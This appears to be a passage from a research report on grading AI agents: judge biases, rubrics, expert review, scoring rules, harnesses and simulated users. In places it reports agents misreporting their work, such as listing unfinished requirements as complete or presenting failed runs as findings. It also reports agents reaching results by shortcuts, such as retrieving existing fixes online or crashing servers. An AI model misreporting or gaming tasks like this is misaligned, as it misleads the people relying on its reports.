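The direction of position bias can change from one study to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked whichever answer came second, in both orders, for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for only 27. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A correction that works on one kind of task may therefore make grading worse on another.

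Repeating the test with the outputs in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first output would give the same verdict each time. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a strong position bias even though their verdicts were almost identical every time.

Judges were also known to prefer longer answers, but this preference seems to have faded. For all 21 of Norman and colleagues' judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011. The study used only one set of grading instructions, so judges could still prefer longer answers under other prompts.

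A judge can show *self-preference*, a tendency to overrate its own output, when it grades a single piece of work against a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on HealthBench. Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. One possible cause is that a model's own writing tends to be predictable to it, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text they find predictable.

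Self-preference matters for ClawTrack, where Claude Opus 4.8 is both the judge and one of the models being judged. Its working process received the highest average score, 0.670, ahead of Opus 4.7 with 0.660. Wu and colleagues had three other models regrade a set of trajectories, and the average correlation between the judges was 0.81. That is high, but a small bonus for the judge's own work could still account for a lead of 0.01.

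### Repeated verdicts, panels and human labels

A judge can give different verdicts on the same work. When Peng and colleagues repeated their coding test on a fifth of the benchmark, the judges' overall accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.08 points. That is small compared with the 19-point range in the LiveMCPBench reruns, where the agent's work and the grading criteria could also change. Taking the majority of three to five verdicts improved accuracy, but further votes added little. Voting cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.

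Combining different judges might also correct those errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes on RuVerBench, where the mistakes of any two overlapped on average by 16% on research and 21% on coding. But adding weaker judges can make a panel less accurate than its best member. In an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels on its own, but only 57.1% in a majority vote with two weaker models, one of which had matched just 19.4%.

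Even two capable judges can give very different scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three research agents. The two judges ranked the agents in the same order but agreed on only 78.5% of the individual criteria (a kappa of 0.53). OpenAI's agent scored 62% with Claude as the judge and 77% with Gemini, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

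Small changes to the judge's instructions can also affect its accuracy. Telling judges to accept only complete and explicit evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on RuVerBench's coding items by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Asking about several criteria in one call saves money, but every judge that Peng and colleagues tested this way became less accurate on coding items with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points.

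To find out which settings work for their own task, builders have to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. They can also use those labels to improve the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on students' chemistry answers, where a judge without examples agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of criteria. Five graded examples raised agreement to 80.7%. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%. *DIAL* (2026) combines several judges. It estimates and removes each one's position bias, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to people's preferences.

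None of this helps if the evidence isn't in the text. A judge that only reads a program may overlook a button that does nothing when clicked. Some benchmarks therefore use an agent as the grader. SLR-Eval surveyed 26 coding benchmarks that AI companies had cited in the past year and found two that do this. In one of them, Vibe Code Bench, the grading agent opens the finished web application in a browser and works through it as a user would. Like any other agent, the grader can make mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button and reporting a fault that isn't there.

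### Good ideas that the rubric doesn't contain

A rubric doesn't fully solve the problem of having no answer key, because it lists only the ideas its writers expected. An agent earns nothing for a valid point that isn't on the list.

This problem applies to SLR-Eval because its agents review software designs. Each of its 58 tasks starts from a real proposal to change a project such as Linux, Python or Kubernetes (a system that runs programs on groups of computers). The agent gets the proposal and the project's code from that time, and must list the proposal's flaws and suggest fixes. The rubric comes from the project experts' public review of the same proposal.

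One of the Kubernetes proposals would have assigned processors one at a time to jobs that need several at once. If two jobs each need four processors and the system has only four, each job could receive two and wait forever for the others. The experts noticed this problem, so an agent that points it out gets credit.

If the agent reports a flaw that the experts never mentioned, the review can't show whether the agent is right. SLR-Eval leaves such points *unjudged*, with neither credit nor penalty. That rule alone would encourage agents to submit every objection they can think of, so a point that contradicts the experts' conclusions counts as −1.

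For example, one group has three criteria, with weights of 2, 1 and 3. An agent that meets the criteria with weights 2 and 3 but doesn't address the one with weight 1 scores (2 + 0 + 3)/6 = 0.83. If it contradicts that criterion instead, it scores (2 − 1 + 3)/6 = 0.67. Three models each judge every criterion three times, and the median of the nine verdicts is final. No model can decide the result alone, which limits the effect of self-preference.

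The penalty noticeably lowers some agents' scores. Grok 4.6 at its high setting contradicted the experts 2.1 times per task, which lowered its score from 0.304 to 0.223. But the ranking of the 23 agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.985 between the rankings with and without the penalty.

Leaving a point unjudged protects the agent from an unfair penalty, but the agent still gets no credit for being right. An agent that found five serious flaws the experts had missed, and none of the ones they had found, would score zero. The penalty also relies on the experts' solution being the only good one, so an agent that proposes a sound alternative can lose points if the judges read it as contradicting the experts.

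The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1. SLR-Eval takes this as evidence of a large gap between agents and human experts. But each rubric draws on a discussion with an average of 15 reviewers, and any one of them working alone would probably have missed many of the others' points. The panel of judges was also slightly too strict. Two people checked a sample of 852 verdicts and agreed with each other on 763. The panel differed from them in 32 of those 763 cases, each time withholding credit that both people would have given.

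That check covered only the points on the rubric. Someone who knows the software well enough would have to review the proposal again to determine how many of the unjudged points were good.

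## What do human experts add as graders?

An expert can apply knowledge that nobody has written into a test or a rubric. Suppose an agent fixes a crash on empty files by copying forty lines from elsewhere in the program. The hidden tests pass, but the project's maintainers would probably send the patch back, because anyone who later changes those lines will have to do so in two places. An accountant can see that a workbook with correct totals is too muddled to send to a client.

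### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, had its own staff read one model's patches for 18 tasks and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how agents perform in practice. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed.

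The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR didn't tell them who had written it. They couldn't run the project's tests, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that their own projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

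METR's published figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' passing patches. Dividing by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness gives about 55%, so METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Across all attempts, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24 points below it after.

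The adjustment assumes that all 47 human patches were good and that the maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accept 10% of bad patches, the share of passing patches that are good falls from about 55% to 48%. Because the 68% comes from so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the rate most favorable to the agents, about 30% of the passing patches would be unacceptable.

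The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to quality alone rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

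Rejections for the first two reasons expose false acceptances by the tests. Rejections for code quality are harder to classify because the bug report doesn't mention style. Enforcing an unwritten convention is similar to using an overspecified test, but it is easier to justify because the convention usually protects whoever has to maintain the code. Agents might also follow such conventions if told to. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these problems, and notes that human programmers can usually revise a patch after review, while the agents had one attempt.

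The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and a maintainer would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. That seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 61% of the failed patches they regraded passed once a model had loosened the tests. Some of the difference must come from the maintainers' stricter standard, since they also turned down working code for its style. METR's sample is also tiny, and the two studies selected their failed patches differently.

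### Is it as good as a professional's work?

Much office work has no formal acceptance step like merging code. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore asked experts to compare pieces of work and judge which was better. They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that the professional made in response.

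For the public tasks, other experts from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranked the products. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the human's work.

In these results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with experts rating 47.6% of its products as good as the human's or better. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but the experts' reasons are still informative. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as correct calculations, and lost mainly on formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring layout errors. The researchers then told it to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A script that checked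 only the numbers in those files would not have detected the formatting errors or the improvement.

A comparison doesn't show whether the losing work was usable. When further experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they preferred the model's version in 23% of ratings. They judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's in almost half, unfit for use in about 26%, and catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in 3%. The win rate counts all of these equally as losses.

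GDPval's requests describe the job in more detail than most managers would. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### The standard for an employee

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly and scored the results with the criteria it would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee,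 and made one attempt without help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its count of the failures may well have been right, but a person who knew the experiment's purpose could see at once that the report addressed the wrong question.

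In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for two newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, but neither met the employee standard on any task. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

One explanation is that hand grading measures something the index doesn't. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to contain work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Chance may also contribute. If the November round was about as small as October's, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the real difference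 could be 5 points or 30.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model judge might have missed some of what the staff saw.

### A year's work to grade one model

In GDPval, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. At median wages for their occupations, that time costs $86, though people this experienced probably charge more. A professional took 404 minutes to do the task, so a first review took about a quarter as long.

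Testing one model on the 220 public tasks requires 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly a year of full-time work, or somewhat less if graders rank several models' products together. A developer can't wait for that much grading, or pay for it, with every new version.

Users of agents face the same cost, because somebody has to check the work before relying on it. Suppose a professional lets GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is worse than their own. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time, so the expected time is

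4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

only 11% less than the 404 minutes of working alone. A model that wins less than about 27% of the time (109/404) saves nothing, however fast it works. GPT-4o won 12.5%, and using it this way would have slowed the professional down.

### Recognising the author, and repeating the test

Graders may also guess who made the work. The GDPval researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. In METR's study, a maintainer might have remembered a human patch from years earlier. Neither study measured how much these clues affected the verdicts.

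Standards differ between employers, and a few graders aren't enough to show by how much. In METR's study, Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so nobody can separate the project's standard from that person's taste. According to Hong, two Claude models analysed a data centre well enough to meet Epoch's standard for a contractor but not for an employee. Another organisation might have accepted the contractor's standard.

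A hidden test will produce the same result next year, but experts change jobs, and those who stay may change their minds. METR expects that open-source projects may shift their standards as agents write and review more of the code. Having later panels review METR's 47 human-written patches again would partly address this problem. If a panel accepts far fewer than the original 68%, the graders have probably become stricter. With so few patches, though, a shift of ten points could easily be chance.

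The tasks can change too. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Fable had scored 100% on that task, keeping it would have raised the model's average from 65% to about 68%. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but also makes it more likely that no model will meet the standard on any remaining task.

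### When experts are the yardstick

Experts disagree with one another, which limits what comparing an automatic grader with them can prove. In GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI trained a model to imitate the experts' comparisons, and it agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures don't show that the model is five points short of perfect, or that 71% is the highest agreement a grader could reach.

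A simple model shows why that is wrong. Suppose each comparison has one right verdict out of two, and each expert finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which gives *q* ≈ 0.82.

A grader that was always right would therefore agree with a single expert only 82% of the time. The same reasoning gives OpenAI's grader an accuracy of about 75%. Comparing it with the majority verdict of three experts, who would be right about 92% of the time, changes the figures:

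| Grader | Accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI's automated grader | 75% | 66% | 71% |
| Another expert | 82% | 71% | 77% |
| Perfect grader | 100% | 82% | 92% |

Only the 66% and 71% in the third column are measurements. The rest follows from generous assumptions. Real experts can also declare a tie, and they may share the same mistakes. If most of them are too easily impressed by attractive slides, a grader trained on their choices will learn that bias and may agree with them more often than a perfect grader would. Adding more experts with the same bias wouldn't reveal the problem.

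Experts' mistakes, like any grader's, also shrink the gaps between agents' scores. In the simple model, a true lead of 10 points appears as about 6.5 points.

Graders agree more often on narrow questions than on broad ones. The two groups of annotators in Peng and colleagues' study agreed on about 90% of verdicts when they checked work against a single criterion, while TripScore's travel planners agreed on about 72% when they judged whole itineraries. Builders can therefore get more consistent grades by asking experts narrower questions, such as whether a workbook's totals are correct. But a script could often answer those questions, and builders hire an accountant to learn whether the workbook is fit to send.

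## How much does a score depend on the set-up and the counting rule?

Even if a grader judges every part of an agent's work correctly, the published score still depends on choices made by the benchmark's builders. They decide whether a half-finished job earns credit and how many attempts the agent gets. They also choose the harness, the computer it runs on, and the websites, databases or simulated people the agent deals with.

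### All or nothing

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the job in 0.97²⁰ = 54% of attempts. The agent would score 97% on a benchmark that gives credit for each step and 54% on one that counts only completed jobs. To complete 90% of its jobs, it would have to get 99.5% of the steps right.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. If the agent never makes more than one mistake per attempt, 60% of its attempts contain a mistake and 40% succeed. If all its mistakes fall in the same few attempts, perhaps because it sometimes can't log in, 97% succeed. A partial-credit score of 97% is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 40% to 97%.

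The gap can be much wider in practice. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, tested 11 models on 101 programming assignments in a simulated company. The agent starts from a short handover note and has to collect the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and the company's records. Hidden tests then check its code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, gives the figures by model:

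| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

Missing information explains only part of the gap. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, their test pass rates rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code on average, so the agents had many other chances to make mistakes. The agents also reported unfinished work as done, and 31% of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 listed as complete failed their tests.

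Overspecified tests could produce the same pattern, because a single unfair test prevents completion no matter how much the agent knows. The figures above can't rule out that explanation.

An all-or-nothing rule can't distinguish between agents when they all fail. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) had agents rebuild a program, given a working copy and its documentation but not its source code. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and the median task has 770 tests. None of the nine models passed every test on any task, so they all scored zero on the main measure. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

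With so many tests, even a very good program is likely to fail at least one. If it had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 tries. The real odds would be better because many tests run the same code.

Yang and colleagues also report the share of tests passed, but they consider it useful only for comparing models. One failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. For example, a rebuilt database might pass everything except the few tests that save data to disk.

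Strict scoring works better when some agents can do the whole job. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), agents work through 56 simulated nine-hour days at a company. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

### Credit for part of the work

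Builders can instead award points for *milestones*, intermediate results such as finding the right reservation or reproducing a bug. This distinguishes an agent that gets halfway from one that never starts, and it shows developers where agents go wrong. Unfinished work can also be useful. A trip plan with flights and hotels but no restaurants still saves the traveller time.

In other jobs, doing half the work is worse than doing none. An agent that cancels a passenger's old flight and then fails to book the new one has completed half the steps and left the passenger without a flight. Scoring by milestones may also penalise an agent for reaching the right result by different steps from those expected, as sequence matching does.

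The score also depends on how the builders divide the task into milestones. Suppose an agent finds a booking but fails to change it. It scores 50% if finding and changing the booking count as one milestone each, but 75% if the builders split the search into three milestones.

Regression tests are an especially easy source of points. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), agents look for bugs in interactive software, and each task has one test for the bug and one regression test. All 15 agents passed the regression test on at least 97.5% of tasks, but the best agent, Grok 4.6, passed both tests on 59.0%. If each test were worth half a point, Grok would score 79.5%, and an agent that changed nothing would score about 50%.

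ProgramBench reduced this problem by running its tests on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. Before quality checks, the dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average. Better tests lowered that to 3.7%, and ProgramBench then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. *sudo L7* (2026) calculates partial credit but ranks models by the share of attempts that meet every criterion marked as crucial or critical, so an attempt can pass despite a minor fault. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives each attempt a score and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Raising that threshold to 0.90 reversed the order of roughly one in eight pairs of models when they were ranked by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts. Thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 made much less difference.

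Builders also need a rule for attempts that produce no valid grade. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) counts them as zero, while sudo L7 leaves them out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models, because the other tasks were too hard to set up. A model that solved 350 tasks would score 73.4% out of 477 but 70.0% out of 500.

### One attempt or several

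An agent can attempt the same task twice from the same starting point and get very different results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in online business software, one model attempted a task several times from an identical starting state. It earned 0 of 28 points on one attempt and 19 on another.

Researchers describe repeated attempts with two measures. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

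pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%.

The more useful measure depends on whether someone can pick out the successful attempt. A programmer can ask for four repairs, test them and keep one that works, so pass@4 is relevant. An airline can't offer a passenger the best of four conversations, and a successful fourth attempt wouldn't undo a wrong charge on the first. The airline needs an agent that succeeds every time, which pass^k measures.

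An agent's average success rate across a benchmark doesn't determine its pass@4 or pass^4. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 80%, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%. Researchers therefore have to repeat each task to find out how consistent an agent is.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. Most of its failures must therefore fall on particular tasks, and a company that knew which ones could leave those to its staff. Qwen3.8-27B was much less predictable. It succeeded on 51.7% of its attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks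 at least once, but only 10.9% every time.

Repetition also magnifies the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a grader randomly rejects 5% of correct attempts, an agent that never fails would have a pass^20 of only 36% (0.95²⁰).

Estimating these measures takes care when there are few runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs. Raising 0.8 to the fourth power gives a pass^4 of 41%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. The standard method calculates the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain only successes. Here that is 70 of 210 groups, or 33%.

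Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most published scores come from a single run of the benchmark. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified and ran each set-up ten times. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. If a new model beats its predecessor by two points on one run each, the difference may be due to chance.

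### The harness can change the winner

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses. One was nano-agent, a minimal harness that they wrote themselves, and the other was R2E-Gym, which has more features. These are the average scores for two of the models at their recommended settings:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

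Devstral-2 scores twice as high as DeepSWE-preview in one harness and about the same in the other. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. Using the same harness for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

OpenAI's models showed a similar effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists GPT-6.2 Astra in its *Results* with a score of 100% in November 2026. The model used a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

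ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses in its results for an earlier version of the model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
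| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the setting for how much the model reasons before acting shifted its score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about three in the adapted one.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one to show what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the higher, adapted score, points out that commercial developers tune their harnesses to each model, so that score may be closer to the performance customers get.

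The choice of set-up affects which company appears to be ahead. ARC Prize's list puts GPT-6.2 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2, by 100% to 97.7%. On the standard harness, Fable leads by 79% to 70.3%, based on the Fable score in another post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Memory, time and internet access

The computer that runs the attempt can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The strictest set-up stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded the resources listed for the task. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 percentage points.

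Preventing crashes accounted for little of that gain. Allowing three times the listed resources cut the share of attempts that failed for technical reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further increased the success rate by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, for instance, some models start by installing several large software packages. Under a tight limit they run out of memory before they write any of the solution, while a model that uses Python's built-in tools can still succeed.

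The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless they know the set-ups matched.

Time limits favour fast agents. On SWEeper-Bench, Grok 4.6 took an average of 12 minutes per task and Qwen 3.8 Flash took 102. With eight hours allowed per task, Grok passed 59.0% of the tasks and Qwen passed 57.5%. A one-hour limit would probably leave Grok's score unchanged and cut off many of Qwen's attempts. In ProgramBench, a six-hour limit stopped only 1.9% of all runs, but these included 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's 200 runs.

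A harness may also retry attempts automatically. Retrying after a network fault replaces an attempt that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the harness also retries after a wrong answer, the result is closer to pass@k than to a single-attempt success rate.

An agent with internet access can look up the fix for a programming task instead of working it out. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' version history, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the decline could come from losing legitimate sources that programmers routinely use, such as documentation.

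### A frozen copy or the live world

An agent's score can fall even when the agent, harness and task stay the same. OSWorld's grader began marking correct attempts as failures after website owners removed labels that it checked for. Zhu and colleagues found that this made OSWorld understate agents' performance by 28 percentage points.

Code repair has a similar weakness. Suppose a project needs a date library and its set-up file accepts any version. A harness built next year may install a newer version that returns dates in another format, and a correct repair will then fail the old tests. Builders can prevent this by specifying an exact version of every package or storing a complete copy of the working environment.

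Researchers can also use frozen copies of websites and databases. For each attempt, Li and colleagues reset the records to the same state and give the agent its own copy. Otherwise an agent might book the last room in one attempt, leaving none for the next. With a frozen copy, researchers can test two agents months apart and still give them the same task.

But the flights and prices in the trip planner's frozen copy go out of date, and an agent that does well on a shopping site from 2023 may struggle with the site's current design. Developers also have time to train on a public copy, deliberately or not. The live web is closer to what users face, including pages that block automated visitors. Such pages stopped some agents in the computer-use audit by Dong and colleagues. But if an agent scores lower on the live web in June than in March, the only reason may be that a website has changed.

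Researchers who use live sites can reduce the effect of site changes on scores by rerunning the reference solution before each round of tests, to catch tasks and graders that have stopped working. They can also test the old and new agents on the same day, so that both use the same version of each site.

### When a model plays the user

The language model that plays the user can also determine whether the agent passes. Suppose a passenger's script includes requests to move to a flight on 12 May and add two bags, but the model requests only the flight change. The agent changes the flight as asked, and the end-state check fails it because the bags are missing.

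Simulated users also behave very differently from one benchmark to another. Li and colleagues use a cooperative customer who has a fixed goal and gives more details when the agent asks. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) bases its users on recorded sessions with coding agents. One set of instructions describes a busy coworker who opens with a vague request, avoids long discussions and reveals missing requirements one at a time as the work progresses. An agent that asks careful questions at the start would do well with the customer but would learn little from the coworker. An agent that quickly shows a first version might do better with the coworker than with the customer.

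*CoworkerBench* (2026) limits when its simulated coworkers can act and checks every run, but acknowledges that these coworkers may still be more cooperative or patient than real people. That would make the agents' scores too high.

Simulated people can also make a task harder than it would be in real life. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-5.6 Terra plays all 26 colleagues. Cornelißen reports that these colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to wait for an answer in 450 cases, and that Claude never followed up in 153 of them. In a real company, some colleagues would probably have come back with the answer on their own.

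## What common rules for grading agents exist, and do they work?

Two teams can test the same model and report very different scores because they chose different harnesses, counting rules or simulated users. Common rules could remove some of these differences. They could cover three things:

- the *interface*, meaning the file formats and software that connect an agent, a task and a grader
- the *checking procedure*, meaning the steps by which builders find out how often their grader is wrong
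- the *definition of success*, which settles what results the grader should accept.

Many benchmarks could share an interface and a checking procedure. A definition of success is harder to share because it depends on the task and on who wants it done. For example, a repaired program has to work, a changed booking has to satisfy both the passenger and the airline, and a trip plan has to suit a particular family.

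Even benchmarks of the same skill can define success differently. In CVE-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues, agents attack web applications with known security flaws, and making a site unavailable (denial of service) is one of the goals that count. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has an internal benchmark of the same name, where some agents crashed the server without exploiting the intended flaw. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI classed this as cheating and found that at least 4.8% of attempts succeeded this way. Both rules make sense, because a crude crash is enough for an attacker who wants a site offline but doesn't show that an agent can exploit a particular flaw.

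### Shared software and formats

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit that runs models on a set of tasks and scores the results, according to its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. AISI wanted a more consistent approach to safety testing, Say reported in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. AISI accepts new tests for its autonomous-systems collection only if they run in Inspect, according to the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* by Black, Arbeid and colleagues.

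Harbor is a similar framework for agents that work in containers, which are isolated software environments. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Harbor-compatible format in which every task has instructions, an environment, a reference solution and a grading script. For a code repair, these are the bug report, the project's code, the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Another laboratory with these can rerun the task without writing its own grader. But the format doesn't restrict what the script checks. The tests for pylint-4551 require a function called `get_annotation`, so they would reject the same correct repairs in Harbor as anywhere else.

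Programmers build agents with competing toolkits, such as LangChain and CrewAI, and a grading script written for one often can't read the records of another. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a shared standard, in which the grading software sends every agent the same three commands to start the session, advance it by one step and reset it. After each step, the agent returns the same fields: the reply the user sees, the tool calls with their arguments, and a summary of the evidence behind its decisions. An attempt must pass every required check on these fields.

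For the booking, a check could require the reply to mention 12 May and the tool calls to include `add_bags(number=2)`. ECP comes with three graders: a text comparison, a check of tool calls and a model judge. None inspects the database, so an agent that added one bag twice would fail, just as it does under call matching. The record of tool calls also leaves out what each tool returned, so a grader can't tell from it whether the airline's system accepted the change. The agent supplies the evidence summary itself and could describe a check it never made.

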